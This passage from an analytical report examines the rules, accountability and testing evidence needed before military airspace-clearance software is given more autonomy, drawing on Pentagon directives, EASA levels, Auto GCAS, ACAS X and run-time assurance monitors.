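Trump's memorandum applies to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt, so it covers airspace software with learned components. It requires such systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A supervisor who can cancel a clearance before the gun fires would meet that standard. Staff who find a bad clearance the next day and correct the software might also meet it, even though the correction would come too late to prevent a collision. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to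 approve an action in advance, and its section on accountability doesn't cover collisions, only free speech, surveillance and civil liberties.

The revised targeting doctrine describes an expected move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement describes practice rather than a requirement, and it doesn't specify whether an airspace clearance counts as critical.

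Congress might impose a firmer rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision in the Senate's annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final version when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. Even if the provision becomes law, someone will have to decide whether clearing airspace for a shot is part of using lethal force.

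The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by October 2027. The mission statement quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is about building and sustaining large numbers of affordable drones, and it doesn't mention human approval.

Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required a person to review and approve AI-generated code changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For example, if a programmer uses AI to rewrite a conflict test, a person must approve the new version. The instruction doesn't govern the clearances that the software then produces.

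### Principles for software that isn't a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and systems that are not weapons. Most airspace software falls into the last group.

The five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover all of its AI. They require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI. Engineers must also make it possible to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets on oversight, testing and monitoring.

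These commitments are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told reporters that the 2021 document is "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not an instruction. Her team surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the answers show that the tenets don't reliably shape what the Pentagon builds.

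Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. It also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The principles also apply only if the software counts as AI. A program that uses only geometry might not qualify, even though its errors would be just as dangerous.

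### A drone, a helicopter and a rocket

Suppose that a JAGIC in a war abroad has software that can make three kinds of decision.

| Decision | Main rules | Who is responsible | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute an unarmed supply drone | Airspace control order; AI principles if the software uses AI | The headquarters controlling the airspace and the unit flying the drone | Only if the commander requires it |
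| Move a crewed helicopter | The same, plus Army flight regulations | The headquarters for the instruction, the pilot in command for the flight | Not the instruction, but the pilot decides whether to carry it out |
| Clear the path of a guided rocket | Directive 3000.09 for the weapon, but probably not for separate clearance software | The commander who authorises the shot and the headquarters that clears the air | A person must select the target; no express rule covers the clearance |

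The directive doesn't apply to the supply drone, because the drone is unarmed and the software isn't a weapon. A commander could let the software change the route without human approval. If the drone then hit a helicopter, investigators would want to know who had allowed automatic rerouting in that airspace and what tests supported the decision.

The helicopter's pilot provides a human check. Army flight regulations give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, so the pilot can refuse a route that leads into bad weather. But the pilot usually can't tell whether the software has overlooked a rocket. The same applies to an attack helicopter, since moving it out of the way isn't a use of force. The division can delegate only the authority it holds, so it can't let software redirect an Air Force jet unless the air commander agrees.

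The rocket is the hardest case. If it flies to coordinates a person has chosen, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's standard of human judgement applies. Software that checks the airspace and reports the result to an officer is probably a separate, non-weapon system. If engineers connect this software to the launcher so that the rocket fires as soon as the air is clear, it is much harder to argue that the software is separate from the weapon.

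Even that connection might not make the weapon autonomous. The directive's glossary lists the timing of a shot among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided that an operator controls the choice of target. The Army could therefore argue that a person made the decision that matters when selecting the target. The argument is sound if the target is an enemy mortar and the sky is empty. It is much weaker if a friendly helicopter may be crossing the rocket's path, because the person who chose the target several minutes earlier couldn't have judged where the helicopter would be.

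An ordinary artillery shell has even less coverage, because the directive excludes unguided munitions.

### Who answers for a wrong clearance?

Under American military practice, commanders are responsible for what their units do, including the work they delegate. If a rocket hits a friendly aircraft after a wrong clearance, the commander who authorised the shot can't pass the blame to the software. The officer who gave the clearance may also be at fault if they ignored a warning, and so may the officials who approved the software if they failed to test it.

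The law of war requires forces to take precautions to protect civilians, so a careless clearance that endangered an airliner could violate it. It adds few requirements when the victims are friendly soldiers, and a mistaken shot at an army's own helicopter is normally a matter for a safety investigation and military discipline.

In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had misidentified the helicopters, and the crew of a radar plane controlling the area hadn't warned them. Only one officer faced a court martial. He led a team of controllers on the radar plane, and the court acquitted him. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that courts may convict no one even when everyone involved has a superior who is formally responsible. If software were involved, investigators would also have to decide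 how much of the blame belongs to its developers and testers.

### NATO, the political declaration and the UN

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. They call for clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to AI in general, including airspace tools. But they are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and don't require a person to approve each action.

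The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. It counts decision-support software as military AI. Under the declaration, states should use such systems within a responsible human chain of command, and train users to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. These provisions fit an airspace cell well, but the declaration isn't legally binding. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the final text, from November 2023, removed that provision.

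The main United Nations talks concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the states taking part agreed on nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Draft texts from 2025 describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Clearance software could be one of those components, but only in a system that also identified or selected its own targets.

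States have struggled to agree even on a definition of autonomous weapons. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that no definition had been agreed internationally, and that many people borrowed the Pentagon's from 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban. The expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. A new protocol would not take effect until six months after 20 states had consented to it, and then only for states that had consented, so none could be binding by the end of the year.

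In 2024 the UN General Assembly also asked states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Airspace software fits this category better, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are non-binding recommendations.

### Why the EU's AI Act doesn't apply

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. But Article 2(3) excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers a private company that sells airspace software to an army as well as the army itself.

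The law's recitals justify this partly on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. They also describe international law as the more suitable framework for military AI, although international law has no specific rule on it yet, as the UN talks show.

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If a European army lent its software to a civilian agency to keep firefighting aircraft and drones apart, the Act would apply to that use, even if nobody had changed the code. Whether the Act required human oversight would depend on how it classified the system.

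### Sharing the sky with civil aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, doesn't regulate military aircraft directly. It treats them, along with customs and police aircraft, as "state aircraft". Under Article 3(d), governments agree to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft.

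This duty is binding but general. It falls on the government that writes the rules, and it doesn't specify a separation distance or require a human controller. A government could meet the duty with automated software if it had good evidence that the software kept airliners safe. Allowing untested software to route drones near an airway would be hard to defend.

Rockets and shells aren't aircraft, so an annex to the convention covers them separately. It requires those who plan activities hazardous to civil aircraft to coordinate with the air traffic authorities. Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war, so the convention protects civil aircraft less in wartime, when they are in the most danger.

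In peacetime each state has sovereignty over the air above its territory and decides who controls it. In the United States the FAA controls it and sets aside restricted areas for military training. An Army division can use its software to allocate airspace inside a restricted area while the area is active, but the software can't give the division the right to use the air outside. The Army and the FAA were arguing over this kind of permission at El Paso. No state has sovereignty over the high seas, and a military crew that stops following civil air traffic procedures there is responsible for keeping clear of civil aircraft.

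### Is there a gap?

Supporters of the current rules can argue that command responsibility already covers airspace software. Commanders have long relied on maps, weather reports and artillery computers without a weapons review for each one. On this view, the commander should restrict or stop using an unreliable tool.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos's Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

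Ramos uses the story to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", though the air above a modern battlefield is much less orderly than that phrase suggests. His story also shows the limit of command responsibility. He accepted full responsibility, but that couldn't correct the reports he relied on, just as it couldn't correct a false track on an officer's screen.

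Legal review also takes time, and people can die because of the delay. A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. It also says that non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, won't face extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover airspace software, but under the same approach, a tool used to clear a rocket for launch would face less legal review than the rocket itself.

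CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes the opposite view, that the software linking a kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. A commander can't inspect a trained model or repeat months of tests just before a battle, so someone has to inspect and test the software earlier. The GAO's findings support this argument because they suggest that voluntary principles don't ensure this work gets done.

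Such a definition could cover too much, since fuel planning and weather software also affect whether a battery can fire. A narrower definition would cover only software whose wrong answer could by itself remove the last barrier to a shot. A clearance tool would usually qualify if the battery fired based on its answer, but a program that planned fuel deliveries would not.

If clearance software were reclassified as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive would require realistic testing, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the software off. The software would still be exempt from the senior review, and the directive still wouldn't require a person to approve each clearance.

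## Under what conditions could the software be given more autonomy?

Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover separate clearance software, so American commanders can largely decide how much such software may do alone. They can hand over authority to it in five steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the officer does | Nearest European civil level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows that a drone is in a shell's path | Works out what to do | 1A |
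| Recommends | Lists ways to remove the conflict | Chooses one and gives the orders | 1B |
| Acts on consent | Prepares the orders and sends them after approval | Approves or refuses | 2A |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the orders after a set pause | Watches and can cancel | 2A or 2B |
| Acts alone | Sends the orders at once | Responds to alerts, or isn't involved | 3A or 3B |

### The European levels

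The levels in the last column come from guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. They describe how much authority the user keeps. Authority is the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

At levels 1A and 1B, the user makes all the decisions. At 2A, the software can carry out actions, but the user can check every decision and stop every action. At 2B, the software makes some decisions fairly independently, though the user can still intervene in any action. At 3A, the user steps in only when an alert shows that safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At 3B, nobody supervises the software.

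If an officer can cancel any clearance but has six seconds for each, the system is formally at level 2. In practice the officer can't check every decision, so the system works more like level 3A. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

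EASA sets a system's level by the most it can do. A program that could clear shots on its own would therefore need the evidence required for that level, even if commanders normally kept the function switched off. This is a good rule for an army too, because commanders will be most tempted to switch the function on during a battle, when nobody has time to test it.

The levels apply only to systems that contain a trained model. EASA will at first keep such models out of the most critical functions, because developers still lack accepted ways to meet some of its hardest objectives. An army that followed the same policy probably couldn't rely on a trained model alone to keep a rocket away from a helicopter. Guidance on level 3 is newer. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposal covering level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

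### Which tasks should come first?

The same error rate can be acceptable for one task and not for another. If the software is wrong once in every 1,000 times it holds a drone on the ground, a unit loses some reconnaissance time. At the same rate, one in every 1,000 rockets it clears flies through airspace where there may be a friendly aircraft.

Pausing a shot is the easiest action to automate, provided an officer can lift the pause. If the software fails to pause a dangerous shot, the officer can still refuse it. A needless pause delays the shot, which matters a great deal to soldiers under mortar fire.

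Next, the software could hold and reroute drones in airspace reserved for them. Clearing shots through that airspace is a further step, because a shot it clears could destroy a drone, though it would not kill a crew. Clearing shots near helicopters should come last.

Drone-only airspace is safe to automate only while it contains no crewed aircraft. If the drones need a minute to get out of the way of a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second, the software must detect it at least 3.6 kilometres from the zone. When an unidentified track comes within that distance, the software should hold the drones and hand the decision to an officer.

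Civil regulators have also started with drones. In July 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas by exchanging planned routes through software, without air traffic controllers separating their drones. The flights stayed below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft.

### What evidence does each step need?

Each step in the table below also needs the evidence for the steps above it.

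| Before the software may | Commanders need |
|---|---|
| Inform | Measured errors in its tracks, including during jamming, and a count of the aircraft it missed |
| Recommend | A comparison with the staff's decisions in shadow mode, and tests on rare and hostile cases |
| Act on consent | A measured rate of unsafe orders that get past both the software and the officer, and complete logs |
| Act unless stopped | Proof that officers can notice and cancel a bad order in time, and a safe fallback for lost links |
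| Act alone | A low failure rate for that particular task, an independent monitor, and a tested way to withdraw authority |

In shadow mode, the software receives the same data as the staff and makes its own decisions, but it sends no orders. Airmen did something close to this in 2023 when they ran ASTARTE alongside their usual control software.

In shadow mode, a program can agree with the staff at a high rate and yet miss every unsafe shot. If ten of 1,000 proposed shots are unsafe and the staff refuse exactly those ten, a program that clears everything agrees with them 99 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to count how many of the unsafe shots a program being tested refuses. Even if it refuses all ten, it could miss up to 26 per cent of unsafe shots in the long run. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, it would have to refuse about 300 unsafe shots in a row, which at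 this rate would take 30,000 proposed shots to collect. Developers can collect unsafe cases faster by adding them to replays, as long as they resemble real ones. Experts also need to review the disagreements, since the staff may be wrong.

Before allowing software to act once an operator consents, commanders need to test the software and its operators together. The test should mainly measure how many unsafe orders get past both, because people check less carefully when the software is usually right.

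If the software acts unless an officer stops it, it must first pause long enough for the officer to veto a bad clearance. The officer might take ten seconds to notice the problem, 15 to judge it and five to reach the battery, so the pause would have to last at least 30 seconds. That may be no faster than asking for consent. Acting by default saves time mainly when the officer is busy and doesn't answer, and in those cases nobody is checking the clearance.

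A civil accident in March 2026 shows how little time there can be to correct a mistake. Preliminary data suggest that a controller at LaGuardia Airport in New York cleared a fire truck to cross a runway 12 seconds before an airliner touched down. By the time the controller told the truck to stop, it was already entering the runway. The collision killed both pilots. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* reports that the airport's automatic warning system failed to activate and that the truck had no transponder. A person gave that clearance, but a bad clearance from software would be just as hard to reverse in time.

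Testers can cut the communication links to check whether permission to fire lapses and drones follow their lost-link plans. The logs should record the information the software had as well as the order it gave. EASA wants such records for monitoring safety in service and for investigating accidents.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If the software fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the software clears fewer than one unsafe shot in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

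A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000. Good software can also fail such a test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 200,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure.

Exercises are too short to provide 300,000 clearances, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. A two-week exercise would provide 1,400, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 470 if none failed. Live flight trials of AI are smaller. In April 2026, an AI-controlled jet based on the F-16 completed 27 intercepts of a crewed aircraft in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Even if no attempt failed, 27 are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

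Clearances in one exercise are also not independent, because they share the same weather, terrain, radios and opposing force. If the software fails only when an enemy falsifies satellite positioning data, and nobody does so in the exercise, none of the 1,400 clearances will reveal the fault. The count also restarts from zero whenever the model is retrained.

An exercise without crashes does not prove much about the software's safety. The Department of the Air Force's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) lists yearly rates between 0.42 and 1.48 destroyed aircraft per 100,000 flight hours from 2016 to May 2026. At a rate of one per 100,000, an exercise with 1,000 flight hours has a 99 per cent chance of losing no aircraft. If new software doubled that rate, the chance would still be 98 per cent. Testers learn more by counting how often aircraft come closer than the required separation, because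 this happens far more often than a collision.

### What can simulation add?

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can complete 300,000 one-minute encounters in five hours. It can also repeat an encounter with one detail changed, such as a report that arrives ten seconds late, and simulate collisions without hurting anyone.

Simulated air traffic may not resemble traffic over a battlefield. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes one widely used set of encounters, which comes from a statistical model built on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. The model also reflects how civil controllers intervene. It would poorly represent a valley full of small drones and artillery fire.

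*Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger last-moment avoidance may not suit testing a system that keeps aircraft comfortably apart. An army would need separate sets of encounters for testing whether software can reroute drones several minutes ahead and whether it can stop a shot that is about to be fired.

Developers can also use simulation to search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision. This finds weaknesses much faster than simulating random encounters does, but it doesn't measure how often the software would fail, because the search steers towards failure.

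Situations missing from the simulator can easily cause more failures than all the situations it includes. Suppose 1 per cent of real situations are unlike anything simulated, and the software fails in one in 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, ten times the target, even if it never fails in the simulator. No number of extra simulated trials would reveal these failures, but running the software in shadow mode during real operations can, if staff record the situations that the simulator didn't include.

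### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots already fly with software that takes control from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a jet's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, the system rolls the jet upright, begins a 5 g climb and then gives control back. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

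Testing of Auto GCAS ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the system fails less than once in about 560 recoveries. That was good enough because it acts when the pilot is otherwise likely to die, so even a system that failed once in 560 emergencies would save the other 559 jets. Needless or dangerous interventions are a separate risk, which is why "do no harm" comes first.

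The record in service is strong. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports Lockheed Martin's figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The company sells the system, but this kind of claim is easier to check than most. In one case that Shapiro describes, the instructor at first couldn't tell whether the system or the student had recovered the jet, but the cockpit recording showed which had. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground.

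Poor data helped delay the system. The software worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the accident study he had received "did not have denominators". When he added flying hours, the pattern of deaths became clear and the case for the system became much stronger. The Army's published time saving for RAMS also lacks a denominator.

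Clearing artillery to fire is very different from the task of Auto GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The ground stays where the map shows it, and pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the pilot can override the system. Auto GCAS acts when doing nothing would kill the pilot, whereas an aircraft in a shell's planned path is safe as long as nobody fires.

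On the same fighters, the software's authority can differ by task. AFRL also developed software that avoids other aircraft and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. It needed only a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations before it could enter service, and the lack of one was still delaying it as the laboratory prepared for tests on the F-35 in 2022. A jet can carry its own terrain map, but it needs current data to locate other jets.

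### The ACAS X family

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a predicted collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites modelling which suggests that TCAS cuts the risk of collision to about an eighth when only one of the two aircraft has it.

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a large set of rules, and changing one rule can affect the rest in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, they used probabilities to describe how aircraft and pilots behave, and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation. In large sets of simulated encounters, near collisions were 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Researchers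 proposed this approach in the 2000s, and the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

ACAS X has versions for airliners, helicopters and drones of different sizes, each with manoeuvres that suit the aircraft. In airliners it only recommends a manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react. If the other aircraft's estimated position is very uncertain, ACAS X gives no instruction to climb or descend. An airspace cell's software could likewise withhold clearance for a shot when its tracks are poor.

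Worldwide, jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly 100 times lower than in 1970. The collision avoidance system TCAS is only partly responsible, because air traffic control, transponders and training also improved. TCAS also handles only the few conflicts that flight planning and controllers don't resolve. Software that planned a division's airspace would have to handle all the conflicts, and small drones may have no collision avoidance to correct its mistakes.

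Giving software authority can also leave pilots with conflicting orders. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner's crew to descend while their TCAS told them to climb. They descended and collided with a cargo jet whose own TCAS had told its crew to descend, killing 71 people. An army has to decide in advance which order pilots follow when the software's conflicts with the controller's.

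### Automated planning between drones

The civil drone systems resemble airspace software more closely, because they plan traffic as well as avoiding collisions at the last moment, but the evidence for them is weaker. For example, Chen and colleagues tested their air-taxi system only in simulation.

Their collision estimates also depend heavily on a collision avoidance system that they assumed but didn't simulate. They assumed it was ACAS X and would leave only 0.5 per cent of the risk. If it worked no better than TCAS does when only one aircraft is equipped, it would leave about 12.5 per cent, and the estimated number of collisions would be 25 times as high. That comparison is pessimistic, because ACAS X performs better than TCAS and both aircraft might carry it. But small military drones may carry neither system, so an army couldn't make the same assumption.

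### A simple monitor over a complex system

Run-time assurance puts a simple, verified monitor over a system that is too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a basic version with a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. When the monitor predicts that the complex controller will break a safety limit, the switch hands control to the backup. Auto GCAS works this way, with a roll and climb as its backup.

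The monitor can determine when to intervene by calculating what would happen if the backup took over now. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in 25²/(2 × 5), or 62.5 metres. The planning software can steer it freely until its distance from the edge of its zone falls to 62.5 metres plus a margin for position error, when the monitor triggers braking.

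Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a smoother method. Their monitor predicts the path of the backup manoeuvre over a fixed period. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path and checks that the aircraft ends in a state from which it can stay safe. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes the pilot's command with the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

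When λ is 0, the pilot has full control, and when λ is 1, the backup does. This avoids the sudden loss of control that a switch causes.

The monitor was tested in 14 scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16. A pilot tried to break limits on g-force, height and location, and the monitor prevented every violation. If the scenarios had been random trials, 14 successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence, and the flights helped to check that the monitor worked on a real aircraft. The monitor can also supervise AI, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot.

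An airspace cell could apply the same idea to orders by extending the geometric check on a learned planner's routes to include track age and sensor coverage. If an order failed the check, the cell would hold fire and keep drones in their zones. Similarly, EASA's view is that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if something independent fully verifies their output.

The monitor can stop a gun from firing, but it has no backup manoeuvre for an ordinary shell already in flight. Its proof also assumes that the position data are correct. If false satellite signals make the drone appear 100 metres from its true position, a monitor that starts braking 62.5 metres before the edge of the zone may let the drone leave it.

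### Taking authority back

Before the software acts alone, commanders need to decide what would make them stop it. Suppose they accept one loss of separation per 1,000 drone reroutes, and the software makes 500 reroutes a day. They should expect one loss every two days on average. If the losses are independent, three or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 70 days. Three or more in a day is therefore a reasonable trigger for withdrawing authority, although it will occasionally be a false alarm.

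The software should also lose authority before it makes a mistake. This could happen automatically when position reports become too old, when a sensor fails or when the monitor starts blocking many more orders than usual. Requiring the software to get consent before acting would often be better than switching it off, because staff could still use its calculations. They would also have to reduce traffic. Any officer on duty should be able to take authority away, but only a senior commander should be able to restore it, and only after an explanation of what went wrong.

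### How war speeds up delegation

On 12 May 2026 Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that his staff had quickly handed work to AI in the war with Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station. On the first day of the war, a small team used AI tools to convert the data to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds. Conley said the new process put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

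Conley also said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he did not say how many. To support this claim, analysts would have to estimate how many aircraft would have flown into danger without the warnings. He also gave no figures for false warnings, missed threats or secrets the tool released by mistake.

The case concerns intelligence, not airspace control. A crew that receives a doubtful warning can check it against other information or take a longer route, but a wrong artillery clearance may send a shell towards a helicopter within seconds. The case is still good evidence of how fast delegation can happen. Conley's staff moved people out of the process in a day, while Auto GCAS took nearly three decades to develop and bring into service. An army that expects the same pressure should test the higher steps in peacetime, even if it doesn't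 plan to use them.

### Does a faster enemy leave no choice?

Some people in the defence industry argue that enemies' use of AI will determine how much autonomy the software is given. Colton Wood, the chief technology officer of Digital Force Technologies, told the conference that Barrett covered in September 2026 that American forces would always be "on our heels" if their defences didn't evolve with the threat. He and his fellow panellists expected enemy AI to be fast, reckless and less closely supervised. Companies that sell defence technology benefit from this argument, but it could still be right.

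The argument for removing human approval to save time is stronger when approval causes more of the delay. In the earlier mortar example, the crew is still in place 72 per cent of the time when clearance takes five minutes. If approval takes 30 seconds of that, removing it raises the figure to 74 per cent, and the artillery would catch about 24 more crews in 1,000 missions.

The army has to weigh that gain against the unsafe shots that the officer would have stopped. If the officer would have stopped 0.3 per 1,000, as in the earlier example of a reliable program with a relaxed operator, the artillery catches 80 more mortar crews for each extra unsafe shot. If jamming makes the software ten times as error-prone, the officer would have stopped three per 1,000, and the gain falls to eight crews per unsafe shot. The numbers are invented, and most unsafe shots would miss. But the example shows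 that removing the officer makes least sense when the data are bad, which is also when the staff are likely to be busiest.

Speed matters much more in defence. An attack drone that appears 1.5 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, arrives in 30 seconds, so an approval that takes 30 seconds comes too late. Yet crews who thought they were under attack shot down the Tornado in 2003 and the Super Hornet in 2024. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest in situations where defenders have already killed or endangered friendly crews. An enemy could also exploit fast software by using false tracks to make it hold fire or move aircraft into danger.

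A commander can sometimes get the speed of automatic fire by making the decision to fire in advance. He could close a small ring of airspace around a base to all friendly aircraft and allow the defences to fire automatically at anything that enters it. No one would approve each shot, but the commander would have chosen the place and hours and accepted the risk. This works only if every friendly crew knows about the ring and can stay out of it. The crew of a damaged jet returning without a working radio or transponder might not know about the ring or be able to avoid it, so the base would need a way to recognise the jet or another place for it to land.
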